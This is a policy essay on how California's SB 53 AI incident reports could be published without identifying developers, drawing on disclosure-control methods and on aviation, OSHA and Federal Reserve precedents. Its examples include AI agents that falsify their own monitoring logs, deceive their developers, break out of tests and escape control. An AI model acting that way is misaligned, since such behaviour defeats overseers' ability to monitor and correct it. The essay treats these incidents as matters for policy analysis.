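| Details pointing to A | Probability that it was A, out of 6 developers | Probability that it was A, out of 60 developers |
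|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 2% |
| One | 55% | 9% |
| Two | 88% | 38% |
| Three | 98% | 79% |

The second detail adds less if it is connected to the first. For example, if every company that handles travel bookings rents from the same supplier, naming the supplier adds nothing. But readers rarely start out thinking all six developers are equally likely. If news coverage had already convinced them there was a 50% chance it was A, with the rest divided equally among the others, the first detail alone would raise that to 86%.

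An account that partly identifies a developer can also harm a company that had nothing to do with the incident, because readers may guess wrong. If there is a 55% chance that the developer is A, someone who accuses A will be mistaken almost half the time, and A could clear itself only by disclosing its own record.

### The rules for industries with few firms

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for small industries. If a county has only one steelworks, a table of steelworkers' wages in that county shows what that company pays.

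One way to protect individual records is k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying characteristics with at least k − 1 others. Suppose OES published three case reports that each concerned "a coding agent in internal use in the spring". The set would be 3-anonymous, because a reader who knew that Larkmoor had such an incident couldn't tell which of the three was Larkmoor's. But if the agent falsified a log in all three, the reader would still learn that Larkmoor's agent had falsified a log. And if all three incidents happened at Larkmoor, its reports wouldn't be mixed with any other company's, so OES would have to count developers as well as incidents.

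For tables, agencies usually set a minimum cell size, the fewest contributors a published number can have. They often add a dominance rule, withholding a number if one contributor accounts for too much of it. The main US count of jobs by industry withholds a figure if it covers fewer than three establishments, or if one firm has more than 80% of the area's employment in that industry. InContext's *What Do You Mean the Data Are Suppressed?* calls this the "80/3 rule". The Economic Research Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, has had a stricter dominance rule. According to *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), its policy required at least three observations and let no respondent make up 60% or more of a total without that respondent's written permission.

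In the earlier example, Larkmoor had 36 of the five developers' 40 incidents. Either dominance rule would have prevented OES from publishing the total of 40, because Larkmoor's share was 90%.

Withholding a risky number, called cell suppression, is the most popular way to protect tables of business statistics, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*. But withholding one number is rarely enough, because readers can work it out from the row and column totals. Suppose OES wants to hide the single incident in the second row of the invented table below because only one developer contributed to it.

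| | Internal use | Public use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceived its developer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| All other incidents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If OES hides only the 1, a reader can recover it by subtracting 5 from 6. OES therefore has to hide other, harmless numbers too, which statisticians call complementary suppression. It has to hide a second number in the same row and another in the same column. It also has to hide the fourth inner number, because a reader could use it to recover the other three.

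Even then, the totals limit what the hidden numbers can be. *SDC Tabular data, methods*, a set of slides from Statistics Denmark, uses a table with these same totals to show that the top-left number must be between 3 and 6. Anyone who learns one of the four hidden numbers can work out the other three. The slides suggest requiring a wide enough range of possible values for each risky number.

These rules would leave OES with very little to publish. With six developers, a minimum of three means that half of them must have had the same kind of incident before OES could publish a number for it. If only two developers reported anything all year, OES could not publish even the total.

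OES would also have to decide how much to explain about how it protects confidential data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the job counts, does not share the details of its methods so that the protection "will maintain its strength", according to BLS's *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*. Readers of a job table can accept this because most of the table is still published. If most of OES's table were blank, readers would at least need to know whether a blank meant no incidents or hidden ones.

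### What other developers can work out

Developers can learn more from a published total than the public can, because each knows its own count. If Larkmoor and one other developer had seven incidents between them, and Larkmoor had three, Larkmoor can work out that the other had four. If the total covered three developers, Larkmoor would learn only that the other two had four between them, which is a good reason to require at least three developers in each total.

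A larger group doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose six developers had seven incidents between them, five of which were Larkmoor's. Larkmoor can then work out that the other five developers had two. If one of those developers has publicly admitted to two, Larkmoor also knows that the remaining four had none. A member of the public who doesn't know Larkmoor's count can't do this subtraction.

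Competitors could also plant reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that someone could combine crafted reports with published totals to expose a competitor's incident. Suppose OES published a category only if it contained at least three incidents. A developer could file two false reports in a narrow category. If the category then appeared with a count of three, somebody else must have reported an incident.

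This seems risky for the developer in California, since it would have to give the state two false and damaging reports about itself. Using the public incident-reporting portal would be less risky, if OES counted those reports without checking them. OES can prevent most of this by reviewing every report it counts and by setting its minimum as a number of developers instead of incidents.

### Why random noise does not work here

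Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that deals with the subtraction problem. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, which limits how much anyone can learn from it, whatever else they know.

A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding a particular incident to OES's files can raise or lower the probability that OES publishes any given figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the incident was in the files could become at most 73% sure after reading the figure.

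A standard way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the noise typically moves the figure, is

√2 × (the most that the thing being hidden can change the figure) ÷ ε.

One incident can change a total by one, so hiding it with ε = 1 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true total were seven, the published figure would be between five and nine about 86% of the time, which is probably accurate enough for lawmakers.

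But this hides only one incident, and a developer may have had several. If Larkmoor had five, the limit on what readers can learn about whether it had any incidents rises from 2.7 to about 148 (e^5), which offers almost no protection. To hide a developer that may have had five incidents, OES would need noise with a standard deviation of about 7, as large as the total. The published figure would then miss the true total by more than seven about a quarter of the time, and it would be below zero one time in eight.

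OES could raise ε to 5 to bring the standard deviation back to 1.4, but the limit would then be 148 again. Collecting more incidents doesn't necessarily help either. If a wider definition meant one developer could report 80 incidents, as many as OpenAI's admitted losses of control, hiding that developer would require a standard deviation of about 113.

Differential privacy works much better for large populations. A census office can add or subtract seven people from a city of 100,000 without misleading anyone. OES has so few developers that any noise large enough to hide one of them would also hide most of what the total was supposed to show.

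### How the Federal Reserve's totals exposed banks

The Federal Reserve has had to deal with totals that pointed to individual companies. It runs a lending program, called the discount window, for banks that need cash quickly. Banks are reluctant to use it because investors may take borrowing as a sign that a bank is in trouble.

The Fed publishes its balance sheet every week, with separate figures for its 12 regional Reserve Banks. Until March 2020, the regional figures showed loans on a separate line. The figures didn't name borrowers, but a bank borrows from the Reserve Bank for the region where it has its headquarters. If there were rumours about Wells Fargo and lending by the San Francisco Fed suddenly jumped, investors would conclude that Wells Fargo had borrowed. Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability gives this example in a Macro Musings podcast interview, *Steven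 Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*. He also cites the chief executive of PNC, a large bank in the Cleveland district, who complained that any borrowing by his bank would show up immediately in the data.

On 19 March 2020 the Fed merged each region's loans into a much larger line that also included its securities. The Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2020) explains that the change was meant to help encourage banks to borrow. National lending through the discount window had just risen from $11 million to $28.2 billion in a week. The new line totalled $4.6 trillion across all regions. The Fed still published the national loan total elsewhere in the same release, so readers lost only the regional breakdown.

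The merger hid the loans from casual readers, but an analyst can still estimate them by subtracting each region's estimated share of the Fed's securities purchases, which are public. This is even easier when the Fed isn't buying securities, because a sudden rise in the merged line is then probably lending. In the week that Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Wall Street Journal published a chart of borrowing by region. Kelly (2024), in *Weekly Fed Report Still Drives Discount Window Stigma*, concludes that the report still reveals a large bank's borrowing in a given region. He wants the Fed to combine more of the figures, but the Federal Reserve's *H.4.1* for 22 July 2026 has the same regional table and merged line.

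Kelly thinks the 2023 chart did little harm by itself because the increases were in San Francisco and New York, where investors already knew which banks were in trouble. A sudden rise in Cleveland could have started a run on a bank that nobody had suspected. New York Fed research found that investors became more sensitive to banks' weaknesses after the banks' first discount-window loans in March 2023, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility*. This finding doesn't establish that investors learned of the loans from the regional figures.

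OES would repeat the Fed's mistake if it tried to hide a number by adding it to numbers that people can find elsewhere. Deception is the only one of SB 53's categories that can include a harmless incident, and the press would probably report a harmful one. If OES merged the categories and published a total of seven incidents, and newspapers had reported one fatal loss of control, readers could be fairly sure that the other six were deception.

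### Categories or narratives

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry, suggest that standardized incident reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. They acknowledge that the categories must also be narrow enough to show important differences between incidents, and that a rare combination of categories can identify a company just as a narrative can. If the publisher protects rare combinations with noise or suppression, they may disappear from the published data. The incidents lost this way are often the ones people most need to hear about, because they are new.

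The paper's proposal is sensible for a system with many reporters, since the paper focuses mainly on attacks on AI agents, which could happen to any of the thousands of organizations that use them. It would work less well in California, where six developers can supply enough reports for only one or two categories. The paper offers the proposal as a possible solution and doesn't test how often readers can identify a company from categories or from narratives. It leaves open how much detail to disclose, but suggests giving fuller versions to courts and to people who need to reproduce an incident.

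A detail helps identify a developer if it points to that developer more than to the others, whether it appears in a narrative or as a category. "Agent handling travel bookings" would raise suspicion of developer A as much in a table as in a story. A detail that is equally likely at all six developers leaves each with a 1/6 chance of being the source, however vividly OES describes it.

The details in a case report that could apply to any developer are often the ones that other developers can learn from. In Larkmoor's case, an editor could leave out the university's server and keep the falsified log, which would protect the company, and readers would lose little useful information. If the cause was unique to Larkmoor, though, the editor couldn't explain it without risking identifying the company.

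The disadvantage of free text is that an editor can miss a clue to the developer's identity. A former employee may recognise the developer from an odd phrase or a passing mention of a software tool that means nothing to OES. OES could reduce this risk by listing the facts, checking how many developers each one could plausibly describe, and then writing a short account itself. It should avoid publishing a developer's own words.

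### What the remedies would cost

Wider categories are the easiest remedy. "Monitoring failure" protects a developer better than "agent altered its own monitoring log", because more developers are likely to have had one. But an engineer can learn very little from a label as wide as "monitoring failure" or "configuration error".

OES could instead combine several years. If four developers a year reported incidents, a three-year table might include enough developers to keep the narrower label. But lawmakers would then wait up to three years for a breakdown, and the models involved would probably be out of use by then. Since OES must report every year, it would make sense to publish the total annually and the causes less often. The three-year periods should not overlap. Otherwise, a reader who knew the figure for 2027 could work out the one for 2030 by comparing the figures for 2027–2029 and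 2028–2030.

Delay can protect a company even if readers recognise it, because by then the company may have fixed the problem and the information may be too old to damage it. Delay doesn't make the company harder to recognise, and may make it easier as lawsuits and former employees reveal more. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, requires the Fed to publish discount-window transactions, with the borrowers' names, after about two years. Ackon and Ennis use these data in *The Fed's Discount Window* to study how banks borrow. Two years would be far too long for a warning about a flaw that other developers may share, so OES would need to send out the technical lesson quickly and delay the rest of the account.

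Adding companies to the scheme helps only if they could plausibly have had the incident. In the example with 60 developers, two details left A with a probability of 38% because all 60 were equally likely at the start. If 54 of them were small companies that had never run an agent on their own systems, a reader would immediately rule them out and be left with six. Adding companies would also make the total harder to interpret, because it would mix incidents at the most advanced developers with incidents at companies whose models can do much less.

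A lower threshold for incidents, which California is considering, would give OES more incidents to combine. How much this protects developers depends on how evenly the new incidents are spread across them. If six developers had seven each, OES could publish the total of 42 and probably several categories. If one had 37 and the others had one each, the 80/3 rule would still block the total. That is quite possible if one developer searches its records more thoroughly than the others. Readers would also need separate figures for serious incidents, because the minor ones would otherwise obscure them in the total, and those figures would be as small as before.

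OES could adopt the Economic Research Service's exception for written permission by asking developers whether it may publish details that its rules would otherwise remove. A developer that has already described an incident on its website has little reason to refuse, and OES could then link its account to the developer's. For other incidents, OES has to choose how much risk of recognition to accept, because with so few developers no method can remove the risk and still leave much worth reading.

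## How confidentiality and naming change what developers report and do

How much the risk of recognition matters depends on how developers respond to it. Supporters of confidentiality predict that developers will report more incidents, and describe them more frankly, if the public never learns who had them. Supporters of naming predict that developers will take more care if their incidents are made public under their names. Both could be right. A state that published names would then receive reports of fewer incidents, but fewer might also occur.

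There is little research on how companies respond to confidentiality and naming. Wei and Heim found little literature on anonymity in schemes that compel companies to report. The best evidence on confidentiality comes from aviation, where most of the people who report do so as individuals. Workplace safety provides the best evidence on naming, but there the regulator finds the violations itself.

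### When aviation regulators promised not to punish

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported an incident, and for others involved in it, unless there had been a crime, an accident, recklessness or gross negligence. It also promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them. But Reynard, who directed the NASA system that replaced the programme, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules.

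The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a circular dated 31 March, announced the change, and NASA took over on 15 April. In its first three months NASA received 1,464 reports, of which 1,407 contained something relevant to safety. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Without a count of the reports that the FAA had received on its own, we can't tell how much of this was due to the transfer. But the FAA had already offered a waiver and a promise, so pilots evidently lacked a reason to believe the promise.

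Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the authorities cannot use a report against the person who filed it, although they can still punish that person if they learn of the offence some other way. Under "transactional immunity", a person who reports an offence escapes punishment for it. The FAA narrowed its waiver, a form of transactional immunity, in 1979, and the reporting system kept growing. Reynard concluded that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but that "use immunity is essential".

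Denmark went further with a new aviation reporting law in August 2001, and it has figures from before and after the change. Until then, journalists could obtain Danish pilots' reports and prosecutors could use them, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* says air traffic controllers kept quiet about aircraft that had come too close together because they feared punishment. The new law made it an offence to fail to report, or to reveal who had reported. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

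Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. This smaller rise is more informative because two aircraft getting too close is serious under any rules. The regulator had issued a long list of events that controllers must report, including minor ones, so many of the 980 reports probably concerned events few controllers would previously have thought to report. If aircraft came too close about as often in both years, controllers had not reported about two-thirds of these cases in the earlier year.

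Pilots also reported more. Reports about flight operations in Denmark rose by over 75%. In 2002 the country, which had just over 6,000 licence holders, received 3,617 reports of all kinds.

These figures can't isolate the effect of confidentiality, because Denmark made other changes at the same time. Controllers could now be fined for not reporting. Their employer held briefings to answer their worries about confidentiality, and hired six investigators and recording specialists who told each reporter what they had concluded. Pilots and controllers also had a new reason to report their own mistakes, because if a pilot reported a controller's error, the controller was protected only if she had reported it too.

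New Zealand's experience suggests that hiding a reporter's name achieves little if the report can still lead to punishment. Its aviation regulator would remove the name of anyone who asked, but people rarely asked, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The regulator believed many people still hesitated to report. It blamed laws that made carelessness an offence, and wanted Parliament to change them so that only recklessness would be one.

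### Hospitals and railways

Much of the evidence from hospitals concerns what people expect to happen. In a 2005 survey by Weissman and colleagues, cited by Wei and Heim, 69% of the hospital leaders surveyed in six American states thought that compulsory reporting to the state without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital. Hospital leaders have an obvious interest in saying so. Only 22% of those in states that already disclosed hospitals' names were willing to have their own hospital named, but this was a higher share than in the other states, so some of the fear may fade once people have lived with disclosure.

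The American railways are a closer parallel to AI than the airlines are, because a railway company decides whether its staff can take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, with much the same promise of confidentiality, and had NASA run it. Even so, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

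SB 53 avoids this problem by making reports compulsory, but companies can read a compulsory scheme's definitions narrowly. Some American states, for example, did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) showing that companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. Confidentiality would not have closed this loophole. When states closed it, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

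### What naming did for workplace safety

The best study of naming concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they regulated in 2016, so most employers could expect to go years without an inspection. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least a set amount, usually $40,000. The release, sent to local newspapers and the trade press, named the company and described what the inspector had found.

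Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the $40,000 cutoff to measure the effect of the press releases. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. If other employers near the first workplace then improved more than those near the second, the publicity is the likely reason. OSHA had not told employers about the cutoff, so they could not have negotiated to stay just below it.

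After an OSHA press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that the reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That number is much less certain than the effect itself, since Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* conservatively put it at 40 or more. The draft also found fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents, which suggests that employers were making work safer and not just improving their paperwork.

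It is less clear whether publicity improved compliance at the companies OSHA named. Johnson (2014), a still earlier draft, found signs that it did, but most of the estimates were statistically insignificant and depended on which workplaces were compared. Because the sample was small, the insignificant results are only weak evidence that publicity had no effect on these companies. Naming may still work mainly as a warning to other companies.

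Employers had good reasons to heed the warning. According to Duke University, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations. But Johnson's draft found improvements only where unions were strong, and customers were not the main reason for them. Workers with strong unions could use news of another employer's violations to demand safer conditions from their own.

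This mechanism may be weaker in AI. The industry has almost no unions, although skilled AI researchers can easily threaten to leave. More importantly, workers who push for a safer factory are protecting themselves, whereas an agent that escapes from Larkmoor is more likely to harm a university or a software company than Larkmoor's own staff, so most of the pressure would have to come from outsiders. But AI developers would all hear about one another's incidents, however far apart they are. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI identified itself in July 2026.

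Some support comes from another field, water pollution. Ohio required factories and other facilities to put up visible signs wherever they discharged waste water. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* estimates that violations then fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8%. The signs did not list particular violations, so facilities seem to have responded to the possibility that somebody would connect the pollution with them.

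### When publicity makes things worse

OSHA's inspectors found the violations before its press officers publicized them, so an employer could not avoid a press release by keeping quiet. The easiest way to avoid one was to obey the rules. SB 53, by contrast, relies on developers to report their own incidents. A developer that wants to keep its name out of the news can either prevent incidents or fail to report them, and the second is often easier.

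A developer could also avoid finding incidents. SB 53's deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so one that never searches its agents' logs may have nothing to report. If the state published every incident under the company's name, Larkmoor's managers might question whether to keep paying an engineer to check the logs.

The best-known example of publicity backfiring comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) found that bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker heart patients had worse outcomes. The published rates took account of how ill patients were, but surgeons knew of risks that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their figures by turning away the patients most likely to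 die.

A named count of AI incidents would similarly let developers lower their numbers by avoiding difficult tests. Difficult tests with capable agents are the most likely to produce an embarrassing incident, but also the most important to run before a model is released. OSHA's approach is less vulnerable to this because employers do not choose what its inspectors look at.

Publicity can still work when companies file the reports themselves. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Victims of a breach often notice stolen money, so a company that hides one risks being caught. By contrast, an AI agent that deceives its own developer may leave no victim outside the company to complain.

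### How much protection SB 53 gives a developer

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA worries about her licence, while a developer has to worry about customers, investors and lawsuits. The developer's report also passes through managers and lawyers whose job is to protect the company from those risks. Even if the engineer who left Larkmoor's proxy open explained exactly why she did it, the company's lawyers might cut her explanation to a sentence. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that fear of liability can distort an organization's internal investigations even when its staff have limited immunity.

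The legal protection is also weaker.

| Scheme | Who reports | Is reporting compulsory? | Is the reporter's name kept from the public? | Can the authorities use the report against the reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Individuals | No | Yes | No, except for accidents and crimes |
| Denmark's aviation system | Mostly individuals | Yes | Yes | No, with exceptions such as accidents and gross negligence |
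| New Zealand's aviation system | Individuals and companies | Yes | If the reporter asks | Not to prosecute, except in cases such as a false report or "unnecessary danger" |
| SB 53 | Companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 contains neither kind of immunity. Nothing in it stops the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and the state may share the report with other agencies without restricting how they use it. A frank report could reveal a separate offence, because the act penalizes large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. Larkmoor would have to consider this before reporting that its engineers had ignored its framework's rule on internet access.

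The exemption from the Public Records Act also doesn't settle whether a developer must hand over a report in a private lawsuit. The exemption covers documents that the state holds, but the developer keeps its own copy of the report and related emails. A plaintiff could ask a court to order the developer to produce them.

By Reynard's test, SB 53 lacks the one protection that a reporting system must have. His test was for voluntary systems, whereas SB 53 legally requires developers to report. But a developer can still decide that a doubtful case does not qualify, or report it in as few words as possible. Reynard thought compulsory systems might produce more reports but more superficial ones, because reporters doubt how the authorities will use their reports.

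### What it would cost Larkmoor to report

Suppose Larkmoor has an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and its managers think there is a 10% chance that the state will find out if they don't report it. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. That is at most 0.02% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

Now suppose that Larkmoor would lose $20 million in profit if customers learned about the incident. If the state discovered an unreported incident, customers would learn of it too, so staying silent would cost Larkmoor an expected $2.1 million (10% of $21 million). The cost of reporting depends on whether customers can tell that the report is about Larkmoor.

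| What the state publishes | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor's name | $20 million | $2.1 million | Silence |
| No name, with a 5% chance that customers recognise Larkmoor | $1 million | $2.1 million | Reporting |
| No name, with a 55% chance that they do | $11 million | $2.1 million | Silence |

The 55% is the chance that readers could identify developer A from a single detail, the travel bookings. With these figures, Larkmoor is better off reporting only if the chance of recognition is below 10.5%. One careless phrase in a case report could therefore keep OES from receiving the next report.

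The state could get Larkmoor to report under its own name by raising the penalty for silence, but the penalty would have to exceed $180 million before staying silent cost more than reporting. Raising the chance of detection is more realistic. If customers punished a cover-up twice as severely as an honest report, Larkmoor would do better by reporting under its own name once the chance of detection reached about 49%. Protecting employees who speak up and sending inspectors or outside verifiers into the company would both make detection more likely.

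Lawsuits change the result again. Suppose a full report would also give the attorney general evidence that costs Larkmoor $5 million on average, and that the state would bring the same case if it discovered the incident itself. An unnamed report with a 5% chance of recognition would then cost $6 million, compared with $2.6 million for silence, so Larkmoor would stay quiet even though the public was very unlikely to recognise it. After California's suit against OpenAI, developers' lawyers will treat this cost as real.

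These numbers are invented, and companies don't decide everything this way. Executives may want to obey the law or may fear that an employee will expose them. Some developers voluntarily disclosed incidents in 2026. The calculation matters most in doubtful cases, where a manager can decide not to report without feeling that she has broken the law. SB 53's definition of deception will produce many such cases.

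### One system or two

Wei and Heim classified reporting systems in industries including nuclear power, medicines, dams and rail, and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. They compared each system's goal, who reports to whom, what counts as an incident, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens afterwards. Regulators usually ran the schemes that required companies to report, while agencies with no power to punish usually ran those meant for learning.

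This review describes how existing systems work and does not test which ones work best. A combination can be rare because few governments have tried it. Denmark is not really an exception, because its regulator chose learning over accountability for most of what people told it. People learn a great deal from its compulsory system, but the regulator got those reports by giving up the power to punish ordinary mistakes.

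A state that wants both could follow Wei and Heim's suggestion and run two systems, one compulsory and one voluntary. California already has the compulsory one. An organization that could neither sue nor regulate developers would run the voluntary one, which would collect reports of near misses and the mistakes behind them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that reflect badly on its own work, and that such an organization would have less reason to avoid them.

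The second system would need limited use immunity. Without limits, developers would have an incentive to send it everything, including incidents they must report to OES, and then claim that the state could not act on them. The immunity should cover only the report, so that the attorney general could still investigate the underlying facts with other evidence. Filing a voluntary report should not excuse a developer from filing a compulsory one. The state could also copy the Danish deadline and protect only people who report within days.

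Deciding which cases to exclude is harder. New Zealand's regulator tried to pass information from safety investigators to its enforcement staff only when someone had been reckless, because a stricter standard would have discouraged people from admitting ordinary errors. That threshold seems about right for AI too. It would protect an engineer who left a proxy open by mistake, but not a manager who knew that agents were escaping and let the tests continue.

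The railways' experience is a reason to let individual engineers report directly, without their employer's permission, as pilots do. A scheme that only companies can join may have very few members. The law would have to override any confidentiality agreement that prevented an engineer from reporting, and the people running the scheme would have to remove trade secrets as well as names before publishing anything.

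Having two reporting systems need not double the paperwork. Wei and Heim describe a US Coast Guard centre that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and passes each to the right agency. An AI developer could likewise file one short factual notice, and the state could choose to publish the company's name from it. The engineers' account of what went wrong would go only to the organization that cannot punish them, because they would write it very differently if they expected the attorney general to read it.

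## What can be learned from totals, and who can check them

Lawmakers passed SB 53 partly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues add that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OES's yearly total will be useful evidence only if readers also know what OES counted, how much AI activity the incidents came from, and what share of incidents developers reported.

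### What a reader needs besides the number

A definition has to specify what counts as one incident, as well as which events qualify. Suppose Larkmoor's agent falsifies its monitoring log on forty nights before anyone notices. Larkmoor could report one incident, because a single flaw caused all the falsifications, or forty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions nobody has answered. It is unclear when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. SB 53 doesn't resolve these questions either. The July attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or about 700, one for each agent that took part.

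Totals from different governments are comparable only if those governments define incidents the same way. The final version of New York's law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The European Union's AI Act uses a different one, which includes serious harm to property but leaves out deception that has not yet harmed anyone, so adding a European total to a Californian one would make little sense.

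Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". Updating the categories keeps them meaningful, but the new totals can't be compared with those from earlier years. OES could reduce this problem by sorting incidents under both the old and new categories for a year or two after each change.

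Even with a stable definition, a count means little without a denominator, the amount of activity to divide it by. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That rise is too large to be chance, but people also used AI more in 2025, so a reader can't tell from these figures whether AI became more dangerous or just more common.

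The best denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose frontier developers had four incidents in 10 million hours of work by their agents one year, and six in 30 million hours the next. The total rose by half, while the rate per hour fell by half. An engineer could correctly conclude that the agents had become safer to run, but a university worried about an agent reaching its servers would be right to think the danger had grown, because its risk depends on how many agents escape, however long they worked. Incidents per model would help show whether newer models behave worse, and incidents per developer would adjust for companies joining the industry.

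SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how many hours their agents work or the number of tests they run. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure did include its number of test runs, which works out to one break-in per 47,000.

The share of incidents that developers report is the hardest of these to know, partly because developers miss some incidents themselves. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Anthropic did not find its three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If developers had ten incidents every year but reported three in the first year and six in the second, OES's total would double without any change in safety.

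Researchers look for patterns across AI incidents, mostly in public databases, but Sidhu and colleagues describe this work as "nascent". Epidemiologists and aviation researchers already use past incidents to forecast future ones. AI researchers would need common categories and reporting methods before they could do the same.

### A rise from two to five, and a total of zero

Suppose OES publishes a total of two incidents for one year and five for the next. Newspapers would report that serious AI incidents had more than doubled. But if the danger was the same in both years, each of the seven incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin landing heads or tails. Seven coins can land in 128 ways. Of these, 21 give five heads, 7 give six and 1 gives seven, so the probability that at least five incidents fall in the later year is

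(21 + 7 + 1) ÷ 128 = 23%.

If OES counts two incidents one year and five the next, a legislator should not conclude much, because luck alone would produce such a rise nearly a quarter of the time. The second count would have to reach nine before luck became an unlikely explanation, since a rise that large would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. A fall from five to two is equally weak evidence that a new safety rule has worked.

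Luck can also hide a real increase. If the average doubled from two incidents a year to four, there would still be a 27% chance that the second year's total was no higher than the first's. Larger totals are much more reliable, because luck alone would produce a rise from 20 to 50 less than one time in a thousand.

These calculations assume that incidents happen independently. But a flaw in a tool that several developers share might cause four incidents in a week, and yearly totals would then vary even more.

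A total of zero is ambiguous in a different way. Suppose four incidents happened and each had a 30% chance of being reported. The probability that OES received no reports is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The table gives the probability of a published zero for other numbers of incidents and other reporting rates.

| Incidents that happened | If developers report 30% | If they report 60% | If they report 90% |
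|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 24% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 8 | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If developers reported 90% of incidents, a published total of zero would be good evidence that they had at most one. If they reported 30%, they could easily have had several. Nobody knows the reporting rate under SB 53, but 30% isn't implausibly low. Before the law protected them, Danish air traffic controllers seem to have reported only about a third of the cases in which aircraft came too close together.

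The table is also optimistic because it treats each decision to report as independent. If all four incidents happened at Larkmoor, its lawyers might decide once that this kind of deception doesn't qualify, and OES would hear about none of them. If the chance that the lawyers decided to report were 30%, the chance of OES receiving no reports would be 70%.

### Device malfunctions that surgeons could not look up

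The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted summaries in place of individual reports for about two decades. Manufacturers normally have to report each injury or malfunction, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. From 1997, a manufacturer could ask to send a quarterly summary of well-known problems instead. In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, counts 108 of these exemptions and argues that they left his staff more time to look for new dangers.

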